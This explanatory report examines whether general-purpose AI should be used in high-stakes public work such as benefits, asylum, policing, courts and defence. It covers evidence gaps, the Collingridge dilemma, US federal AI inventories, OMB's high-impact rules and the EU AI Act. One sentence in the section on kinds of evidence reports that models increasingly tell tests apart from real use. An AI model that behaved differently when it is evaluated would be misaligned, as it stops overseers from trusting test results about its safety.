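# Should general-purpose AI be used in high-stakes domains before its societal effects are well studied?

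## What does it mean to use AI in a high-stakes domain before its effects are well studied?

Governments, hospitals, schools, courts and armed forces are adopting general-purpose AI, meaning AI models that can do many different tasks. Research on how these models affect people and institutions is still limited. Some people think such use should wait for the research. Others argue that many effects appear only in use, so careful use by public bodies is a way to gather the evidence. Much of the disagreement arises because people often mean different things by "well studied".

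### General-purpose AI and high stakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, and they can then summarise, translate, write code or answer questions on request. Narrow AI is built for a single task, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same face.

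Breadth matters because safety testing has usually depended on a fixed task. A regulator approves a drug for a named condition, using evidence from patients who had that condition. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) uses examples from policing to explain how developers can test narrow AI in a similar way. Developers define the right answers in advance, count how often the system misses them, and break the error rate down by ethnicity, gender or age. One police force's findings about a face-matching system are then useful to the next force, since the task is the same. A general-purpose model has no fixed task. The model that drafts an officer's emails can also summarise a witness statement or sort reports about vulnerable people by urgency, and each new use requires only a new prompt. Testing how well it drafts emails provides almost no evidence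 of how well it sorts the reports.

A careful organisation can treat each use as a separate product and test it separately. But the tests take far more work than writing the prompt, and managers may not know about the use. In policing, for example, Relins and Birks note that uptake comes as much from individual practitioners as from formal rollouts. Narrow systems needed labelled data and specialist engineers, so there were few enough of them that auditors had a chance of keeping up.

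A high-stakes domain is an area where a wrong output can deprive someone of life, health, liberty, income or legal rights. (US federal policy uses the term "high-impact" for uses and EU law uses "high-risk" for systems, each with its own legal definition.) Before adding a use to the EU AI Act's high-risk list, the European Commission must weigh the factors in *Article 7*, which include severity, whether the people affected can reasonably opt out, and whether the outcome is easy to reverse. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse. People can ignore a chatbot's recipe if they dislike it, but someone claiming a disability benefit cannot take the claim to another agency, and an appeal may restore the money without undoing the effects of months without it. The stakes also depend on the particular use. A hospital that uses a model to book meeting rooms is working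 in a high-stakes domain, but the bookings don't affect patients' treatment.

### Three questions about one model

Suppose a benefits agency gives its examiners a model that reads a claimant's medical file and writes a two-page summary. This is close to real practice. The US Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes the fund's support for a Social Security Administration plan to improve a tool that analyses medical language in disability claims. In 2024, Britain's immigration ministry, the Home Office, tried out a model that summarises asylum interviews.

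Saying that the disability summariser "works" could mean several things. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers: capability (whether the model does the task well), human interaction (whether the person using it makes better decisions) and systemic impact (what happens to people and institutions when its use is widespread).

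In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists checked every interview summary before any caseworker used it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Factual errors are easier to find than misleading omissions. A summary of a disability file might report every diagnosis correctly but mislead the examiner by leaving out a nurse's note that the claimant cannot stand for more than ten minutes. According to a legal opinion on the Home Office tools, reported by the immigration-law information service EIN, the tools create new text that filters the source material for the decision-maker, whereas an index would only organise it.

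A good AI summary does not guarantee that the person reading it will make a good decision. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians who used the language model GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but they took longer and did not reliably outperform GPT-4 working alone. A later trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but again with no clear advantage over the AI alone. Finding out how well a person and an AI perform together therefore requires studying them together. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Better models do not necessarily fix this, because an examiner who has seen two hundred good summaries in a row has little reason to check the next one against the file.

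The Home Office pilot provides only partial evidence on this point. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, and a spot check found decisions of similar quality with and without the tool. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so the pilot could not show how caseworkers respond to faulty ones, which one would most want to know before dropping the check. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but this is weak evidence because people are often unaware of what has influenced them.

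Different human examiners tend to make different mistakes, but if a single model is widely used and gives too little weight to chronic pain, it does so in every office. Weidinger and colleagues point out that some effects emerge only at large scale, and others are too small to detect in individual interactions but become visible across a whole system. Institutions may also adapt. Doctors might learn which phrases the model keeps in its summaries and write their notes accordingly. They already use AI for automated documentation, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record*, so the summariser may increasingly read text that another model drafted. New examiners might never learn to work through a full file. These are possibilities, and testing the model on old files could not confirm or exclude them.

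An AI system's effects can be better or worse than its performance on a task would suggest. A mediocre summariser could improve decisions if examiners used it as a checklist, and an excellent one could still make an agency worse at noticing its own mistakes.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about such a tool can come from settings more or less close to real use. The benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with known answers or agreed scoring rules, is the furthest from it. For the summariser, this might be a thousand closed claims, with experts' lists of the facts that a summary must contain. A benchmark is cheap to run, and a failure hurts nobody. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real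 use, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

A laboratory study also tests how people use the model. Examiners decide invented or closed claims, half of them with the model and half without, and the researchers can plant errors in the summaries to see who notices. Its weakness is its artificial setting. Participants know that someone is watching, no claimant is waiting for a decision, and the study usually ends before habits form.

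A trial on live cases involves real decisions, and a control group of comparable cases handled without the AI shows what would have happened otherwise. But these trials are often too small. The asylum summary pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. If about half of claims succeed and each case is independent, the standard error of the difference in success rates is $\sqrt{0.25\,(1/334 + 1/95)} \approx 0.058$, so the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but a considerable difference could go undetected in a sample this size. The evaluation itself says the pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups.

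A modest trial could miss an effect that changes the outcome for thousands of people. If the disability summariser lowered the success rate of claims by one percentage point, an agency that decides a million claims would refuse 10,000 more people. A trial would need about 39,000 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

Studies of a whole population come closest to measuring the effects of widespread use. Researchers follow claimants, staff and appeals for years, ideally across offices that adopted the tool at different times, so that late adopters can be compared with early ones. Weidinger and colleagues accept that the direct effects on society may remain unknown until after deployment, though forecasts and experience with comparable technologies can give early hints.

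There is no agreed point at which any of this evidence becomes sufficient. A fairly demanding standard for the summariser might look like this:

| Evidence | What "well studied" could mean |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Experts know how often the current version misstates or omits an important fact in typical files, with separate figures for rare conditions and for different groups of claimants |
| Laboratory study with users | Researchers have randomly assigned examiners to work with or without the tool, and know how often they catch a planted error |
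| Trial on live cases | The agency has a control group large enough to reveal a stated increase in wrong refusals, and has waited for the appeals to finish |
| Study of a whole population | Independent researchers have tracked claimants' incomes, examiners' skills and appeal rates over several years |

No agency could complete this table before first use, because the last two rows can be filled in only through use. No other technology has met such a standard before anyone relied on it. Even a small trial counts as use for the people in it. A ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* states that the Home Office had not yet rolled out the summarisation tool operationally, but the pilot cases were real claims for protection. According to SOAS's event notice *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, applicants do not learn when caseworkers use the tools on their cases.

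So the dispute is about how much evidence is needed, and of what kind, before a given number of people depend on the system. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies cannot wait for definitive proof about every risk, so they should act on the best available evidence, state the uncertainties, and revise controls as more evidence comes in. That seems right, but someone who accepts it can still insist on a laboratory study before a national rollout.

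### The Collingridge dilemma

Some harms become known only through use (economists call this learning by doing, as opposed to learning by waiting), and extensive use is hard to undo. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), he started from the premise that avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing that they exist or will exist and being able to change the technology to avoid them. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. In Collingridge's words, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

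His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, the car was entrenched, meaning that so many other things depended on it that changing it required changing them too.

The disability summariser could follow the same path. In its first month, the agency can switch it off with almost no disruption, but knows little about it beyond the benchmark results. After five years, the agency may have good evidence about wrong refusals, but it may also have cut its examiners, redesigned its files and hired staff who have never worked without summaries. In that case, it could no longer do the work without the software, even though the software would still be easy to switch off.

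Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. General-purpose models also change quickly, while evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so a five-year study may report on a model that the agency replaced in the second year. Waiting while the models are in use then allows them to become entrenched without providing all of the knowledge that Collingridge expected.

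Collingridge's response to the dilemma was to advise making decisions that are easy to correct, since he doubted that anyone could predict a new technology's effects. Mistakes should come to light quickly, do little damage and be cheap to fix. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling explain that this includes preferring options with low fixed costs, choosing several small units over a few large ones, and keeping alternatives available. For the benefits agency, that might mean signing short contracts and having examiners always read a share of claims in full. Reading those claims would preserve the examiners' skill, and the claims could also supply a control group if the agency chose them at random. However, the agency would give up part of the saving that made the tool attractive.

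Croy objects that this advice depends on the foresight that Collingridge rules out. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. If people were as ignorant as Collingridge supposed, they would have no reason to prefer the correctable option. Croy argues that knowledge usually comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the motor car in 1908, because people already knew so much about cars. The objection seems sound, and it means that the early tests are useful even though they cannot reveal the effects on society. If a laboratory study found that examiners missed half of the planted errors, the agency would have good reason to keep paying people to read whole files.

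## Where is general-purpose AI already used for high-stakes work?

One of the fullest public records comes from the United States, where most federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, which the White House Office of Management and Budget posts on GitHub, has 3,611 entries, each an agency's own short description of one use. It covers the period up to the end of 2025, so it is nearly a year old.

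### Reconciling the federal counts

In February 2026 the Washington Post counted 2,987 "active" AI uses at 29 federal agencies, up from 1,684 a year earlier, in an analysis that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government*. OMB's total, last updated in April, is higher partly because more agencies had reported by then and partly because it includes retired systems. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds OMB's file, breaks the entries down by stage. The last row below is the total minus the other rows.

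| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 |
| Pilot | 440 |
| Deployed | 1,040 |
| Retired | 314 |
| No standard stage given | 338 |

Only 1,480 entries are pilots or deployed systems. Counting every entry with no listed stage as in use would raise the total to 1,818, so the Post's "active" uses must include many that agencies were still planning or building. A Veterans Affairs spokesman said that staff had not yet tested or deployed one of the newspaper's examples, a department program to identify possible suicide risks.

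The growth rate of reported government AI uses depends on the baseline. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses. That baseline fits the early count of "more than 1,700" announced in January 2025 by the government's chief information officer in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025). The 2024 file later grew to 2,133 entries, which lowers the rise to 69%. Some of the growth reflects better reporting. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman attributed the jump to changes in reporting. NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase from the 2,133 baseline.

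US federal agencies marked 445 of their AI uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. Veterans Affairs has 215 of them, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55. Figures in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) imply that about 227 were in operation.

The number of uses with serious consequences is probably higher than 445. The high-impact label applies only where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, and agencies interpret that phrase differently. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". The health department marked two of its 447 listed uses as high-impact. Two Justice Department offices included PATTERN, which scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, in the 2025 list, but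 only one marked it high-impact.

None of these analyses gives a total for uses of general-purpose models, which are probably still a minority but growing fast. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that uses of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, out of 1,110 AI uses of all kinds. In the 2025 list, Das and colleagues found that generative AI accounted for more than half of the entries in IT and human resources. Computer vision had its largest shares in health and law enforcement, where many of the high-impact uses are. The 445 high-impact uses are therefore not all chatbots making decisions about people. One entry from Veterans Affairs is an ultrasound scanner, and MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the FBI's nine high-impact uses mainly match biometric data, identify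 vehicles and translate.

The list also leaves out most everyday use of chatbots. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify common commercial AI on a separate form, unless the use is high-impact. On that form, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the form had no questions about what data Copilot handled or who checked its output.

### Health care, benefits and schools

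One of the high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs, "Summarization of Clinical Data", is close to the disability summariser in the opening example. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, went further and gave its clinicians a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads the patient's record during a visit and warns them when a diagnosis or treatment looks wrong. Clinicians are free to ignore the warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

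In welfare, the best-documented federal systems are older predictive models. The Social Security Administration uses one to find disability claims that are very likely to succeed, so that staff can decide them quickly, and others to flag decisions likely to contain an error. Das and colleagues point out that these tools affect claimants even though a human makes every final decision, because the tools determine which files are decided quickly and which are examined closely.

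General-purpose AI is starting to enter decisions about public benefits as a drafting tool. In 2024 Nevada contracted with Google for a system that would read transcripts of unemployment-benefit appeals and draft rulings for a human referee to check. The US health department, HHS, has published a strategy that lists claims adjudication at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid among the processes AI should speed up. This is an aim, and the sentence in the strategy does not commit the agency to letting a model approve or refuse claims.

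General-purpose AI is used on a large scale in education, but mostly for lower-stakes work. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which began in September 2025, aimed to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils access to AI tools, including a version of ChatGPT. The model explains and tutors, and a wrong explanation can usually be corrected, though nobody knows yet how years of such help affect pupils' own abilities. Exam marking has higher stakes. A computer program has scored most written answers in Texas's school tests since the 2023–24 school year, but it was built for scoring, and the state's education agency has stressed that it differs from ChatGPT.

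### Immigration, policing and courts

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) already uses generative AI for high-stakes work. Since June 2025 it has used ELITE, a system from the contractor Palantir, to extract addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets for the division that carries out deportations. ICE says that officers review the data by hand and that ELITE isn't a "primary basis for enforcement actions", but an error could still send officers to the wrong address. Another Palantir system summarises and categorises tips from the public.

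Translation is more widespread. *AI Use by the US Government*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, counts 70 translation uses in the federal list, up from 58. Customs and Border Protection uses an AI translator when no human interpreter is available. Schneier and Sanders defend this because an officer with a competent AI translator is better than one who cannot communicate at all. That comparison is fair for a question about luggage, but a small error in translating an account of persecution could damage someone's credibility, so the better comparison there may be with waiting for an interpreter. In Britain, the Home Office has trialled AI summaries of asylum interviews.

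ICE has also used an AI tool in recruitment, and seems to have acted on its output with little checking. The tool was meant to select recruits with police experience for a shorter, online training course. *Tracking Uses of AI in the Trump Administration* (2026), Revolving Door Project's critical catalogue of press coverage, lists a January 2026 NBC News report that the tool also selected people whose CVs merely contained the word "officer". Some then went to field offices without proper training. It is unclear whether the tool was a general-purpose model.

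Police forces use language models mainly for writing. Since 2024, the body camera maker Axon has sold Draft One, which uses an OpenAI model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft police report. The officer then edits and signs the report. Prosecutors and judges may rely on such reports, so the wording matters even though the software makes no decision.

Courts have also begun to draft documents with AI. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court introduced a generative tool called MARIA in December 2024 to draft case reports and summaries, which the justices' staff revise. The US federal list covers only the executive branch, so it includes nothing about how American judges use AI.

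### Defence

Armed forces disclose the least about their use of AI. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, and most of the evidence comes from contracts, announcements and press reports. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to bring AI agents into military planning and war games. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini, to its roughly three million staff. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude, through a Palantir contract, to help with the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role is unclear. It could have been anything from summarising documents to helping choose a route, and these uses would carry very different risks.

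The Pentagon has also asked companies for AI agents that could help special operations forces weigh the constraints on when a unit may start or continue combat, including the risk of killing civilians. This was a request for ideas, so it doesn't show that the Pentagon has such agents. An Army official named Saling, quoted in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*, said the Army had worked out how to spread AI quickly but not how to quickly train people to use it responsibly.

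### Staff cuts and human review

In most of these cases the model drafts, extracts, flags or ranks, and a person makes the formal decision. This requires people with time to check the model's work. In August 2025 the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, said that AI was "100%" how the government planned to make up for departing staff, according to a Nextgov/FCW report in the Revolving Door Project's catalogue. The health department's civil rights office cited "staffing shortages" as its reason for piloting ChatGPT in its investigations, where the tool helps find patterns in court rulings that affect Medicaid, FedScoop reported. An official at the National Institutes of Health, quoted in Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026), called AI "a boon" for keeping services going with fewer staff, including in the agency's clinical centre.

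In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop to review AI's work was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us".

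Rojas was talking about IT and security, and he wanted the agents to have minimal privileges on networks that staff monitor continuously. He did not propose letting a model refuse food assistance, and at the same event an adviser at Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop. Rojas's remark is therefore weak evidence about benefit decisions, but the shortage he described isn't limited to IT. If an agency adopts a summariser because it has lost examiners, it has fewer people to check the summaries against the files.

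### Chatbots without a fixed use

An agency that officially adopts AI may approve one system for one job, or it may give everyone a chatbot and leave them to find uses for it. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had reported deploying a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA* notes that the health department made ChatGPT available to all its staff in September 2025.

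Staff also use unapproved chatbots. Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British family doctors for *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (2024), and a fifth said they used generative AI in clinical practice. Of those, 28% had used it to suggest possible diagnoses. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, put questions to ChatGPT while deciding whether an insurer should pay for an autistic child's treatment, and included the answers in his ruling. People could debate his use of ChatGPT because he disclosed it, but when a judge doesn't mention using a chatbot, there is no such record to examine.

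People can also use general-purpose AI for high-stakes questions without going through an institution. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. If a hospital postpones deployment, its patients can still arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis, and its doctors can still consult a chatbot on their phones. Postponing does keep AI out of the hospital's official procedures, where patients would have less chance to avoid it. Informal use yields little evidence about AI's effects, because there is usually no record of who used what and no control group.

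### Is adoption slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish the invention of a method from its diffusion, in which organisations adapt their work to use it. Diffusion can take decades. For example, factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around them.

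Adoption is also slower in safety-critical work because nobody can test a complex model in every situation it will meet. For example, a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. A review of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores, found that most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

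The federal figures partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Das and colleagues matched 1,332 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of the 543 that were in pre-deployment in 2024, 75 were in operation a year later, about one in seven, while 128 had been dropped and 269 had not moved on. The matching may have missed some renamed systems, but agencies were hardly rushing to deploy. Drawing on interviews with federal technologists, Brookings blamed a shortage of skilled staff, a cautious culture and slow procurement, the kinds of obstacle Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

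Chatbots have spread very differently. Within about three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, most large agencies had given a chatbot to thousands of employees, who could start using it without redesigning anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many people try generative AI, but argue that it takes up only a small share of working hours. That may still be true in government. A State Department official told the October conference that the department's chatbot saved staff about two hours a week on average, or 5% of a 40-hour week.

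However, hours are a poor measure of what is at stake. An examiner might spend two minutes reading a chatbot's summary of a disability file, then refuse the claim because the summary left something out. The review of 50 applications covered models that predict an outcome for a decision-maker, so it would have missed this case. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that institutions are slow to hand consequential decisions to general-purpose AI. Their argument is much less convincing for the documents people base those decisions on, because staff can start drafting and summarising with a chatbot the day they get an account.

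## What must governments check before such use?

US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo known as M-25-21 that OMB, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. Most of it is about adopting AI faster, but it keeps many of the safeguards in the Biden-era memo it replaced. The European Union has a law, the AI Act, and Canada has a directive under which officials fill in a scored questionnaire. All three reserve the heaviest checks for uses classified as risky, so whether a use gets those checks depends on who classifies it and how.

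### Is the use high-impact?

Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact if an agency relies on the AI's output as "a principal basis" for what it decides or does, and the result has legal force or otherwise matters for people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain purposes meet this definition, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, deciding benefit claims, detecting fraud, and translating conversations that directly inform an agency's decision. AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) reproduces the full list.

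An agency can overturn the presumption by having an official explain in writing why the use does not meet the definition and notify the agency's chief AI officer. The agency should then publish a summary, as far as law and policy allow, but nobody outside the agency has to approve the decision.

The disability summariser would initially be presumed high-impact under Vought's memo, because it helps to decide benefit claims. The agency might reply that the examiner has the whole file and makes the decision. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact even with human oversight, but according to a footnote, AI can also be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. The classification therefore depends on how much examiners rely on the summary, which the memo does not require anyone to measure.

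The Department of Homeland Security has used this route often. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department classed 51 active uses as high-impact in its January inventory and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. One of the 46 was ELITE, the Palantir tool that extracts addresses for deportation officers. The department reasoned that ELITE produces only address data and that this data is not a principal basis for any decision.

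Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this kind of reasoning a fallacy because people cannot review an output without being influenced by it. Her example is a surveillance tower that spots people near the border and alerts agents. Homeland Security classes the tower as not high-impact because it "merely alerts". But the agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Froude seems right about the tower. Her general claim is a weaker reason to class a system as high-impact, because almost anything an official reads has some influence, and a category that broad would not be useful.

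In August 2026, the federal personnel office, OPM, interpreted the same phrase more strictly for recruitment. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) lists four uses that are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing past hiring. Supporting evaluation includes screening résumés and, under certain conditions, scoring candidates. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the applicant's documents, rather than the AI, supplies the justification for the decision. If officials in practice just approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact.

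In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (FedScoop, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, says that such a tool could strongly influence who gets a job and still escape the safeguards. OPM partly addresses this by requiring that officials be able to trace each rationale to the application and that the agency check accuracy by sampling. The remaining problem is whether officials reach the result they would have reached from the source documents alone, as OPM expects. An agency could test this by having some officials judge applications without the AI, but pre-deployment testing is one of the duties that no longer apply once the agency has decided that the use is not high-impact.

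### The seven minimum practices

An agency that accepts the high-impact label must follow seven practices. First, it must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and prepare a plan for reducing risks. Agencies seldom have access to the inner workings of a commercial model, so they may send it queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. The testing has no pass mark, so an agency whose summariser left out an important fact in one file out of twenty would have to decide for itself whether that was good enough.

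The second is an impact assessment, which the agency must finish before deployment and update afterwards. It covers

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and whether the model suits the task
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- a schedule for reassessment
- costs and savings
- comments from an independent reviewer
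- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The reviewer must be someone who did not help develop the system, but they work for the same agency and so may have the same reasons as their colleagues to want it running.

The third practice is monitoring the system for as long as it is in use. Agencies must look for adverse impacts and for changes in the model, its data or how staff use it. This is especially important when a vendor can update a general-purpose model at any time. The fourth practice is training the people who operate the system, and the fifth is suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.

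The sixth practice is a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An existing appeals process meets this requirement. A refused disability claimant can already appeal, but none of the seven practices requires the agency to disclose that a model summarised the file. A claimant who does not know this is unlikely to ask whether the summary left out the nurse's note. The seventh practice is a way for users and the public to give feedback.

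Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. Agencies owe this duty to OMB. According to a footnote, the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue an agency just for violating the memo.

### Waivers and pilots

A chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must base the waiver on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must normally publish a summary.

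Homeland Security's new AI directive has since given its chief AI officer the broader power to waive any requirement in the directive, including the ban on improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Waivers must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the limits in M-25-21 should continue to apply, but the department's own prohibitions have less protection.

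Pilots are exempt from the seven practices under four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency keeps a central record.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to decide.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

M-25-21 doesn't define "limited", so a pilot could last three months or two years. None of the conditions requires an agency to state what the pilot should find out, keep a control group, or set a result that would end the pilot. The exemption makes sense if a small trial produces the evidence for a decision about wider use, but an agency can also use the exemption to run a system with fewer checks.

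### What happened at the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the April deadline and compared their inventories. The table shows some of the results.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
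| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot and gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, while its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
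| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Had not posted updated inventories |

The last row includes Justice and Homeland Security, which together account for 38% of the high-impact uses in the federal list. A missing update does not prove the safeguards were missing, and Homeland Security had been through a partial shutdown of more than 50 days. But agencies had a year's notice, and similar requirements dated from March 2024.

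Veterans Affairs has the most high-impact uses, and its entries are more encouraging because it documented every one still in operation. Many of them are medical, which may have helped, since hospitals are used to this sort of paperwork.

Formal waivers were rare. One was for an Energy Department document-search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. Agencies needed waivers less when they could reclassify a use or call it a pilot. The Copilot decision may well be correct for an office assistant, but Copilot's effects depend on what staff ask it to do.

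Homeland Security posted an updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards and had moved one airport-security tool into the high-impact category. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller-identity tool without explanation and deleted the safeguards it had listed. ICE relabelled a licence-plate tool as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025, and removed its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the earlier inventory had listed it as pre-deployment.

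### What the inspectors found

In September two inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, reported on whether agencies' records of their AI work matched what staff had done. The inspector for the tax agency, the IRS, examined five AI uses and found documents on testing procedures for only one, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Managers said that staff had checked the data but had not prioritised writing down the procedures. Even if they did check it, nobody can repeat or criticise a test without knowing how it was done. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November, seven months after the deadline.

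In April, the Small Business Administration was one of several agencies that reported no high-impact uses. Its inspector general later found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general pointed to a pilot with Palantir, missing from the inventory, that was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. Fraud detection is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so the managers would have needed a written reason for leaving it out. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

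### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. For most of the listed uses, providers check their own compliance. Deployers must monitor the system, tell people when it helps make decisions about them, and assign competent people to oversee it. A claimant in the EU should therefore learn when an agency uses a high-risk summariser, while a US agency could use one without telling the claimant.

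Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers must complete it before first using most kinds of high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harms they might suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national authority that supervises the market.

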